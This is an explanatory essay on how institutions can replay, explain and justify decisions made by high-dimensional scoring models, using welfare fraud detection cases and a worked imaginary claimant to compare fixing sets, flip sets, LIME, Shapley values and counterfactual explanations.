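# Retracing how a high-dimensional model reached its output, and what accountability requires when an institution cannot

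## What an institution is asked when a model has decided

Public agencies, banks, insurers and employers use statistical models to sort people. A bank's model estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a tax authority's model picks which returns an inspector should open. Each model is a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into a number, and the institution acts on that number. Older formulas had only a few terms, so a clerk could check one by hand. Many newer models are high-dimensional, meaning that they take in hundreds of facts or contain billions of internal numbers, and nobody can follow the combined effect of these by inspection. When a person affected by a decision objects, the institution has to retrace it by recovering how the recorded facts led to that output in the model used that day, and it may find that it cannot do so.

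Welfare fraud detection is a good place to study the problem because journalists have been able to examine some of the systems directly. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model file, the code that built it and the data behind it, which the city had disclosed by mistake. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is now testing a model that helps to select benefit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

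### One claim, from database to letter

An imaginary city benefits office, most of whose features have counterparts in Rotterdam, pays income support to tens of thousands of people. One of them is a 34-year-old woman with two children. She cleans offices, her hours change from week to week, and she moved to a new flat on 1 March. On 1 August, a program at the office collects her records from three databases: the population register (address and household), the tax authority's wage records, and the office's own case file, which includes her appointments and caseworkers' remarks.

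The program then prepares the data by turning these records into a row of 300 numbers, one for each of the model's inputs (or "features"). The date of the move becomes 153, the number of days she has been at the address. A caseworker's remark about her attitude becomes a 1 in a column for remarks. Her employer filed June's wages late, so the wage field is empty, and the program writes a zero there because a programmer chose zero for empty fields.

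People forget what coding conventions meant. Rotterdam's model had an input for the recipient's language, with numerical codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, which the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports it did not understand. These recipients were overrepresented among the high scorers.

The model takes the row of 300 numbers and produces a score between 0 and 1, which for this claimant is 0.74. The office has set a threshold of 0.70 and sends everyone above it to its fraud investigators. An official there writes to her, asking for three months of bank statements and giving a date for an interview, but does not mention a model.

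Real offices set the cutoff in different ways. Amsterdam used a fixed score of 0.56 for a smaller model that it built and tried out in 2023, Lighthouse Reports later found. Rotterdam ranked all its recipients and referred the top 10 percent, so whether a person was referred depended on everyone else's scores as well as her own.

When asked whether a model made a decision, institutions often answer that it did not. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's public description of its system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, states that there was no automated decision-making. One official checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision on the benefit. In October 2026, the British department told a member of parliament that it does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social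 Security Benefits*, 2026). Because of the word "directly", this answer does not rule out a model that picks claims for staff to review.

These descriptions are accurate, but they leave out the burden of the investigation itself. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and investigators in Rotterdam reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Choosing who undergoes this is a decision. In the imaginary office, the score and the threshold determine it, and the claimant's name reached the list before any official had opened her file.

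### Where the score comes from

Engineers trained the model that produced the 0.74, and nobody at the office wrote down a rule that leads to it. They took old cases with known outcomes and had a program adjust the numbers in a formula, called parameters, until its outputs matched those outcomes reasonably well. The same parameters are then applied to every new case until someone retrains the model. Rotterdam's training examples were 12,707 earlier investigations (PS News, 2023), each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud".

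Old cases are rarely a fair sample. In Rotterdam, the label "yes fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. About half of the training cases had that label, compared with about 21 percent of a random sample of recipients. Some cases came from anonymous tips or from sweeps of particular groups. Only 52 concerned people under 27, although age was by far the most important input. Even a perfect account of how a score was calculated would not show whether the patterns behind it were trustworthy.

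*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an overview of models that people can read, gives a contrasting example, a points table for sleep apnoea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older and 4 for high blood pressure, and loses 6 for being female. The table also has a few other rows. A woman of 62 with high blood pressure has 2 points from these three, and her age adds 4 points whatever else is true of her. If she asks why she has that score, the doctor can show her the sum.

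An office that keeps its records in tables has good reason to use boosted decision trees. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large comparison of methods for tabular data, describes them as a strong competitor since their invention more than two decades ago. They remain strong in *TabArena* (2025), a similar comparison, though neural networks have caught up when engineers give them more computing time and combine several models.

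A decision tree is a short flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient has lived at her address for fewer than 200 days. Each answer leads to another question or to a final number. In boosting, a program builds one small tree, finds where its outputs miss the known outcomes, builds a second tree to correct those errors, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, or up to 4,500 questions in all. To score a recipient, the program combined her numbers from all 500 trees and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

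A patient official could do that sum. The trouble comes from the branching, and *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) makes this easy to see. The method in that paper also uses boosting, but it limits every tree to one question about one input. The whole model then collapses into a points table:

score = base value + points for input A + points for input B + …

In a points table, each input's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the other inputs. In a tree with several questions, the answer to one determines which comes next, so an input no longer has a fixed number of points. Statisticians call this interaction. Lighthouse Reports found a mild interaction in Rotterdam, where being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 among people with children and by 0.022 among people without. A points table would have raised it by the same amount for both groups. In the imaginary office, the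 153 days at the new address may count against the claimant only because her wage field is zero.

A model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs of inputs that might interact and about 4.5 million triples. Lighthouse Reports had Rotterdam's model on its own computers and could run it as often as it liked. It still judged it impossible to test every combination, so it built a few typical profiles, such as a single mother short of money, to see how they scored.

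Neural networks produce interactions differently. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own "weights", adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. The results become the inputs to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts each one slightly in whichever direction reduces the error on the examples. A network for the office's 300 inputs might have tens of thousands of weights, and language models can have billions. A single weight seldom corresponds to anything an official would recognise, such as income or a missed appointment.

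### What it means to answer for a decision

The claimant has her letter and wants the office to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and its judgement may have consequences for the actor.

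Bovens defined accountability with the governance of the European Union in mind. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the definition to machine learning and derives from it four questions to settle in each case: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. It also argues that people harmed by someone's blameworthy action almost always belong in the forum. On that view, if the office has wronged the claimant, it owes its account to her as well as to others.

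The definition is deliberately narrow, and openness alone does not satisfy it. If the office published its code and every parameter on a website, but no particular forum could question it about them, it would be transparent without being accountable. Bovens also treats the possibility of sanctions as essential, though these may be informal, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For example, Lighthouse Reports (2024) and a Swedish newspaper exposed a model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to flag people for fraud investigations. The journalists asked the questions but had no power to stop the model. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the data protection authority took up the matter in June 2025 and that the agency suspended the model.

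Bovens lists explaining and justifying together, but an office can do one without the other. It might show exactly how the model produced 0.74 and still have no good reason to investigate people on that basis. Replaying the computation and finding which inputs made the difference are also separate tasks.

### Secrecy, lack of skill, and complexity

A claimant who asks how a model reached its decision may get no useful answer. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three causes of opacity that people often lump together. The institution or a company may be keeping the model secret. The people affected by it may lack the training to read code and statistics. Or the model's scale, and the way it combines its inputs, may make it too complex for even the engineers who built it to understand.

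Secrecy is the most common complaint in the welfare cases. Sources inside the Swedish agency told Lighthouse Reports that its algorithms were its "best-kept secret", and recipients whose benefits the agency had suspended did not know that an algorithm had flagged them. Auditors in Rotterdam also found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to the account republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

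The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, compelled if necessary. Institutions object that people who know the rules will game them and that the model is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, grant that either claim can be true in a given case. But they argue that nobody should take such claims at face value, because secrecy can also hide bias or inefficiency from the public the institution acts for. They also think that calling models black boxes overstates the technical obstacle, since an institution can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including what data it was trained on.

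Simply sending the claimant the file would do little to help her. Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports a standard graph of how well its model distinguished the two groups of cases. The newsroom showed the graph to outside experts, including the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who called the model "essentially random guessing". A layperson would have seen a curve slightly above a diagonal line. Staff who understand the system would help, as would independent specialists whom claimants and courts can call on. Officials may also need prompting. Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether particular groups were over-represented among the high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used it.

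Complexity remains an obstacle even when a model's file is public and experts are available to examine it. An institution can avoid this by choosing a model small enough to follow, or it can rely on methods for analysing a large one after the fact. Amsterdam chose a small model, with 15 inputs and a kind of boosting designed for readability. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. It led mostly to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports records that the city shelved it in November 2023. Still, choosing a small model had removed one obstacle to answering an applicant who asked about a score.

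A remedy achieves little if it addresses the wrong cause of opacity. A court that orders the release of a model's 4,500 branching questions ends the secrecy but may be no closer to learning the reason for a decision. Even a model with 15 inputs is as opaque to the claimant as any neural network if it is kept secret.

The claimant asks why the office picked her, probably because she wants to know which facts put her on the list so that she can dispute a wrong one. She would care about the zero in her wage field, but not about a ranking of which inputs matter most across all claimants. The office has other questions, such as whether the rule about empty fields has selected more people whose employers file late, and whether the model finds enough fraud to pay for the investigations. A court would ask whether the office had lawful grounds and gave whatever reasons the law requires. Cofone and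 Strandburg observe that, with disclosure in general, the people a system judges, the wider public and commercial competitors need different information because they use it differently. The office might truthfully tell a court that the law allows it to select claims by risk score, but that would not explain to the claimant why she scored 0.74.

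## Replaying a decision, finding what determined it, explaining it and justifying it

The benefits office could respond to the claimant in several ways, which a careless letter might confuse. It could run the model on her records again and confirm that they produce 0.74, which is a replay. It could identify the facts that made the difference between referral and no referral, which are the operative determinants. It could have a separate program produce a readable account of the score, which is a post-hoc explanation. Or it could argue that investigating her was lawful and fair, which is a justification. Doing one of these well doesn't mean the office has done any of the others.

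### Running the model again

In what follows, x is the claimant's records as they stood on 1 August, and f is everything that turned such records into a decision: the data preparation, the model's parameters and the threshold of 0.70. For this claimant, f(x) is "refer". Replaying the decision means computing f(x) again, with the same f and x, and getting the same output.

If the office takes the row of 300 numbers as x, a replay will reproduce the 0.74, and the zero in the wage column will seem to mean she earned no wages. If x is instead the original records, the replay will also repeat the step that turned her employer's late filing into a zero, and an official who checks that step can catch the mistake.

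A clerk can replay a decision without understanding the model, provided that the office has kept the records and the exact model version. If the replayed output matches the original, that is good evidence that the office has the right version and the right data. The office can then also run the model on altered records, for instance with June's wages filled in, and every test of what determined the decision depends on being able to do that.

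### Facts that flip a decision and facts that fix it

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, propose that an explanation should let an observer tell how far an input was "determinative or influential". "Determinative" has two meanings, which can be seen in an example from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), where a journal's software rejects a paper. The editor might tell the author which changes would have reversed the decision, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Or the editor might say that the paper had more than ten pages in type smaller than 11 points, and that this was enough for the software to reject it whatever else it contained.

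Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) define both ideas exactly in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Let S be a set of inputs, and let z be any other values the inputs could take.

S can flip the decision if f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one z.

S fixes the decision if f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z.

A flip set is a set of inputs that could be changed, with the rest left alone, to change the decision, and a fixing set is one that, held at its current values, guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. All 300 inputs together always form a fixing set, but that is uninformative, so researchers look for sets with no unnecessary members. A flip set or fixing set is irreducible if dropping any member would stop it from being one, and smallest if no other set of the same kind has fewer members. Suppose a model refers people who have a zero in the wage field, and also people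 who have both moved recently and missed an appointment. For someone who meets all three conditions, the wage field alone is the smallest fixing set. The move and the missed appointment together form a larger fixing set that is also irreducible.

Suppose the office's model follows a simpler rule and refers people who have a zero in the wage field and have moved within the last 200 days. The claimant meets both conditions. Together they determine her referral, and changing either would reverse it.

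Under the other rule, the model refers anyone who has a zero in the wage field or has missed an appointment, and again she has both. Either fact is enough for a referral, so changing only one would not reverse the decision. If she gets the wage record corrected, the model still refers her because of the missed appointment.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest asking whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. If the office asked this about the wage field and the appointment separately, the answer would be "no" both times. It could truthfully tell the claimant so, and she would conclude that nothing in her file had led to the referral. She might spend weeks getting her employer to correct the wages and still be on the list, because she needed to challenge both entries at once.

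Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that every fixing set must share at least one input with every flip set. If it shared none with some flip set, every input in that flip set could change, and the decision could flip. The irreducible fixing sets are exactly the irreducible sets that share an input with every flip set, and the same holds with fixing sets and flip sets swapped. Under the "or" rule, the only irreducible flip set consists of the wage field and the appointment, so either one alone is a fixing set.

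An input therefore belongs to some irreducible fixing set exactly when it belongs to some irreducible flip set. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) calls such inputs relevant. Under the "or" rule, the wage field and the appointment are both relevant even though changing either one alone wouldn't flip the decision, so checking for relevance is a better test than changing one fact at a time.

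Complete lists can get long, though. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) uses a model that gives a positive answer if inputs 1 and 2 are both true or if inputs 3 and 4 are both true. For a person with all four, each pair is an irreducible fixing set. Flipping the decision requires making one input in each pair false, so there are four flip sets of two changes each. With ten such pairs, there would be ten fixing sets and 1,024 flip sets.

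### Searching among 300 inputs

Even if all 300 inputs were yes-or-no facts, they would have about 2 × 10^90 subsets. A computer that tested a billion billion subsets a second would need 2 × 10^72 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Each test would also take many steps, because confirming by brute force that ten particular facts fix the decision requires trying every combination of values for the other 290.

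The office can avoid checking every subset because, if a set of inputs fixes the decision, so does any larger set that contains it. A program can start with all 300 inputs held in place and release them one at a time, putting an input back only if the decision could change without it. After 300 checks, the inputs still held in place form an irreducible fixing set. It may not be a smallest one, and releasing the inputs in a different order may lead to a different set.

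The difficulty then depends on how much computation each check takes. For a points table, the program gives each free input the value that lowers the score most, adds up the points, and checks whether the total is still above the threshold. For a single decision tree, it follows every branch that the held facts leave open and checks whether they all end in the same decision. When a model adds up hundreds of trees, a value that lowers one tree's output may raise another's, so the program has to find the combination of values that lowers the total most.

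Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these tasks are for linear scores (such as a points table), single decision trees and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to models that combine many trees.

| Task | Linear score | One tree | Many trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set fixes the decision | easy | easy | hard | hard |
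| Find a smallest flip set | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Find a smallest fixing set | easy | hard | harder | harder |

A task is "easy" if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It is "hard" if no method can guarantee this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The "harder" tasks belong to a class that researchers believe lies beyond the hard ones.

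An institution choosing a model built from trees can remove the difficulty for several of the tasks by keeping the number of trees small. Making each tree tiny isn't enough if there are many of them. Limiting the number doesn't work for models that combine linear scores, because a model with just two is already hard to analyse.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular model may be much easier to analyze. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) cites several methods that compute fixing sets for boosted trees and other combinations of trees. For neural networks, *FAME* (2026) describes an approximate method that handles a standard image-recognition network on which exact methods are intractable. A benefits office whose model combines a few hundred trees may therefore be able to compute fixing sets, but it can't promise one for every claimant.

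The "every z" in the strict definition includes people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of wages, and ruling out a different decision for all of them can push nearly every input into the fixing set. Bassan, Huang and Katz describe a looser version, in which the held facts need only preserve the decision with some minimum probability, say 95 percent, when the other inputs vary as they do in a chosen population. The release-one-at-a-time method no longer works for this version, because holding one more fact can lower the probability. For example, a long record of steady work might make referral less likely. Finding even an irreducible set of this kind is hard for a single tree.

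Another option, proposed in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, is to test a set of inputs only against people on file. With 30,000 past claimants and 300 inputs, one test takes roughly nine million comparisons, which a laptop can do almost instantly. The result is guaranteed only for those 30,000 people.

Bassan and colleagues also found that, with the looser definition and a fixed set of people, a program can quickly identify an irreducible set of inputs that settles the model's decisions on average, even for a neural network. Doing the same for one person's decision remains hard. This is awkward for accountability, because an office may find it easier to tell a parliament what its model generally relies on than to tell a claimant what decided her case.

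### Having every step on record

The model is arithmetic, and a computer can log each operation, so the office can always trace the path from the records to the score. This may seem to make all this searching unnecessary.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, accepts that a programmer can always trace a program's execution but denies that this is enough. One problem is length. A language model with a billion parameters performs about a billion multiplications or more to produce one word. Someone reading a log of them nonstop, at one multiplication a second, would need about 32 years. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, warns against equating being able to see a system with knowing how it works, and this log is an extreme case of the difference.

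A patient official could read the log produced by a network with 50,000 weights, a size the office might use, in about 14 hours. She would still not know what had made the difference, because the log records only the calculation that took place. Whether the wage field made a difference depends on what f would have produced from other records, and the log doesn't include those calculations.

The same is true of a single decision tree, which people usually regard as the easiest model to read. Suppose a tree first checks whether the claimant moved within 200 days, and then, on both branches, checks whether her wage field is zero and refers her if it is. The check for a move is on her path, but it had no effect on the decision. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can contain arbitrarily more redundant checks than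 necessary ones. They found redundant checks almost everywhere they looked, including in textbook examples. Their programs remove them in negligible time.

Reading a path can also hide a determinant. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a tree that predicts whether a user will read an item. The user skips anything long, reads short items that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, the path tests only length and thread, and the paper gives those two facts as the only irreducible fixing set, "by inspection of the decision tree". But this user reads any short item by a known author, whatever the thread, so length and author also fix the decision, which these specialists overlooked in a tree with only three tests.

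Philosophers of science call the office's condition epistemic opacity. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, quotes two definitions from Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea while writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge of its results. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. San Pedro stresses that opacity is relative to the person and comes in degrees. Calling the office's model a "black box" leaves this out, since the model may be opaque to the official who signed the letter but much less so to an engineer with a week to study it.

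Humphreys thought simulations were essentially opaque to humans because their computations are too fast and complex to follow. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to language models, pointing out that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps in real time. Creel convincingly answers the point about speed by noting that even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can examine it afterwards.

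Others dispute Humphreys's emphasis on human limits. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to developers who neglect good engineering practice. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity, including in machine learning, doesn't come from the limitations of the people involved. Benefits models seem to contain both kinds of opacity. Rotterdam could have avoided its unexplained language code 0 by keeping proper notes, but documentation would not have made it easy to follow how 500 trees interact.

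Creel divides transparency into three forms, and an institution can have one without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, including the rule a trained model has learned. Such a rule might be that a recent move counts against people only when their wages are missing. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, down to the line that writes a zero into an empty field. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including its data and hardware. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can corrupt the data even though the code is correct.

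To replay a decision, an office needs the data, software and settings from that run, but it doesn't need to know anything about the learned rule. To find what determined the decision, it needs some functional transparency, at least about how f behaves when the claimant's facts change. It needs structural transparency to understand what a determinant means. Someone who doesn't know how the program treats late filings would read "wage field zero" as "no income". A post-hoc explanation can substitute for functional transparency when the office can't get it directly. An official could have all three forms of transparency and still have no justification for the referral.

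### Is there anything to find?

A more sceptical objection is that "what determined the decision" means only the output of whichever method the office uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, raise a question that could support this objection. They want explanations to reflect a model's true reasoning process, but ask what such a process is and how anyone could compare two of them.

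The objection fails for flip sets and fixing sets, because they follow mathematically from f, x and the values that each input may take. Two correct programs that list all the irreducible fixing sets will return the same list, just as two correct programs will find the same prime factors of a number.

The sceptic is also right that somebody has to decide whether z covers every conceivable person or only realistic ones, and the looser definition also needs a population and a minimum probability. Different choices can give different sets, so an office should state its choices along with its answer. Shares of credit are even more doubtful. If the wage field and the appointment were each enough on their own for a referral, nothing in f makes one of them responsible for 60 percent of it.

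Two models that give the same output for every possible input have identical flip sets and fixing sets, even if they reach those outputs by different internal steps. Telling them apart would require examining the internal computation, for example by searching for circuits in a neural network. The claimant does not need this if she only wants to know which entries in her file to dispute.

### A stand-in that is right 99 times in 100

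Suppose the office gives up on analysing f and trains a small decision tree to imitate it. The tree agrees with f on 99 percent of claimants, and the office takes the reasons in its letters from the tree. This is a simple form of post-hoc explanation. Widely used methods such as LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are more refined, but they also approximate or probe a model from outside.

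Jacovi and Goldberg call the rate of agreement between the tree and the model "fidelity." A tree with 99 percent fidelity can still be wrong much more often about the people with most reason to ask for an explanation. If the office has 30,000 claimants and refers 3,000 of them, the tree disagrees with the model about 300 people. All 300 could be among those referred, in which case the tree would be wrong about one in ten of them.

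The claimant may be one of them. If the tree would not have referred her, any reasons the office takes from it explain a decision the office never made. The office can detect this by running the tree and the model on her records, but even if the results match, the reasons may differ. The tree might refer her because she moved recently, while the model refers her because of the zero in the wage field.

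Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges such an account is challenging a different system's approximation of the model. Leonelli blames explanation after the fact in general, which is slightly too broad. The problem is relying on a second model to explain the one that made the decision. A program that computes a fixing set also runs after the decision, but its result is a statement about f itself.

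An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, but users quickly learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and they do better at their task.

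The office therefore can't establish faithfulness by asking claimants or caseworkers whether an explanation makes sense. Most people would find a letter stating that "you moved recently and your income is irregular" sensible, even though it might be a false account of the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case when legal consequences follow, as when a judge relies on one to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, treating the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in its own right.

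Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist, because any approximation loses information and so must go wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and even single inputs. For the office, that means checking how faithful the explanation of this claimant's score is, not just quoting an average for all claimants.

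### Reasons for investigating her

Suppose the office correctly replays the decision, finds that the zero in the wage field determined it, and tells the claimant. She can now answer that her employer filed late and that a late filing is no reason to investigate her.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, draw on legal scholarship to distinguish an explanation, which identifies the main factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which sets out why the decision was right and just. They add that a legal reason typically appeals to a rule or principle broader than the case at hand. This suggests that the office could test a determinant by restating it as a general rule and asking whether anyone would defend it. For example, the rule "We investigate people whose employers file wage records late" would not withstand a lawyer's scrutiny.

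A decision can also be justified when no fact about the person affected it. For example, the office might lawfully investigate 200 claimants a year by lottery to estimate how common fraud is. If it stored the random numbers, it could replay the draw. It could truthfully tell a claimant that nothing in her file led to her selection, and still defend the lottery as a fair way to choose.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find four purposes behind the legal practice of giving reasons: making decisions better and more just, giving people the means to contest them, respecting the people on both sides as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that explanations generated for people affected by AI systems fail at or are unsuited to the first three, largely because no human had to weigh the reasons before deciding. They think such explanations are good at strengthening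 authority, which worries them because even an unreliable explanation can make people accept a decision.

That verdict seems too harsh when it comes to contesting decisions. If the wage field did determine the claimant's referral and the office tells her so, she knows which record to correct. A letter based on the imitation tree might instead lead her to prove when she moved house, even though that date didn't determine the referral.

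## How post-hoc explanation methods work and how closely they match the model

An office that finds fixing sets too slow to compute will probably turn to LIME, Shapley values or counterfactual explanations. In their basic form, all three only require running the model on altered records and reading the scores, so they work on any model, including boosted trees and neural networks. SHAP is a popular way of computing Shapley values. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, describes LIME and SHAP as widely deployed in finance.

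Explanation methods can be checked against the truth on a very small model. Suppose only three of the 300 inputs affect the claimant's score, which starts at 0.34. The model adds 0.30 if the wage field is zero and she has lived at her address for fewer than 200 days, and 0.10 if she has missed an appointment. All three conditions apply to her, so she scores 0.74. If June's wages were on file, or if she had moved a year earlier, she would score 0.44. If she had kept the appointment, she would score 0.64. Any one of these changes would bring her below the threshold of 0.70.

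### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight.

The program begins by making altered copies of the claimant's record, switching off a random selection of her facts in each. One copy has wages on file, and another has an old address and no missed appointment. It runs every copy through the model and notes the score. It then gives each copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like her real record. Finally, it looks for the points table g that best reproduces the scores, by making this sum as small as possible:

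sum over all copies z of weight(z) × (score(z) − g(z))²

The program also limits the number of inputs in g so that a person can read it. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a model with 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop.

The small model allows only eight possible copies of the claimant's record, so the result can be worked out exactly. If the program gives almost all the weight to her own record and the copies that differ from it in one fact, the table shows 0.30 for the wage field, 0.30 for the move and 0.10 for the appointment, which are the true effects of changing each fact alone. If all eight copies count equally, the wage field and the move get only 0.15 each. The table the office would use to explain her referral then gives her a score of 0.665, which is below the threshold for referral.

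The user of LIME decides how quickly the weights shrink with distance from the case being explained. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticise LIME for making such choices by rule of thumb, and point out that its explanation may then fail to match the model's output even for that case.

LIME therefore measures how the score changes, on average, as the inputs vary within a neighbourhood that somebody chose. It leaves out interactions, because a points table cannot show that her move counts only while her wage field is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggested measuring how well the table fits the copies and showing the user the result. An office that put LIME's output in its letters could print that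 figure beside it.

With 300 inputs, 5,000 copies are a tiny sample of the possible ones, so a second run may produce a different list of reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* lists instability across runs as a known failing of LIME. The office could store the random numbers so that a repeat run gave the same list, but this would only hide the instability. Leonelli considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than none, because it only looks like transparency.

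### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they give each fact about a claimant a share of the gap between that claimant's score and the average score. The program starts with the average score of all claimants, reveals the claimant's facts one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected score. The size of each move depends on the order in which the facts are revealed, so the program averages each fact's moves over every possible order.

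Write v(S) for the expected score when the facts in a set S are hers and the remaining ones are those of a random claimant. With n inputs, the value for input i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of facts in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

The calculation requires information about other claimants. Suppose half of them have a zero in the wage field, many because they have no job. One in five has lived at their current address for fewer than 200 days, one in five has missed an appointment, and the three facts are independent. A random claimant has a 10 percent chance of meeting both conditions for the extra 0.30, and the average score is 0.34 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.39.

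If the program reveals the claimant's wage field before her move, her chance of meeting both conditions rises from 10 to 20 percent and her expected score rises by 0.03. If it reveals the wage field after the move, the chance rises from 50 to 100 percent and the score by 0.15. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the wage field gets the average, 0.09. Similarly, the move gets 0.18, the average of 0.12 and 0.24. The appointment adds 0.08 in any order. Adding these three amounts to the average score of 0.39 gives 0.74.

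| Fact | Fall in score if this fact alone changes | LIME, near copies only | LIME, all copies equal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage field is zero | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Recent move | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Missed appointment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The wage field and the move play identical parts in her referral, yet the move gets twice as much credit, only because fewer claimants have moved recently. If half of all claimants moved house next month, the two values would become equal, although neither her record nor the model had changed. A Shapley value measures how much a fact sets someone's score apart from the scores of a chosen population. It doesn't measure how the score would change if the fact were different. The claimant would see 0.09 for the wage field and 0.08 for the appointment and conclude that they mattered about equally, when correcting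 the wage field would lower her score three times as much.

Shapley values owe much of their authority to Lundberg and Lee's proof that no other way of dividing up a score satisfies three conditions at once. The shares must add up to the score, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These are sensible conditions for dividing something up, but none of them requires the shares to predict the effect of correcting an input. The proof also assumes some way of filling in the inputs not yet revealed. Drawing each one separately from other claimants works when inputs are independent but is unreliable when they are correlated.

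With 300 inputs, the sum has far too many terms to compute in full, so general-purpose programs estimate it from a sample. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model. In a points table with independent inputs, for instance, an input's Shapley value is the person's points for that input minus the average claimant's points for it.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names some inputs (a flip set) and gives other values for them that would have produced a different result, with everything else held constant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000", and adds that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. A program finds such an explanation by searching for records that are as close as possible to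 the real one and get the other decision.

The office could write to the claimant that it would not have referred her if June's wages had been on file. Anyone with access to the model can check this explanation by running the model once, which is a great advantage over a list of weights.

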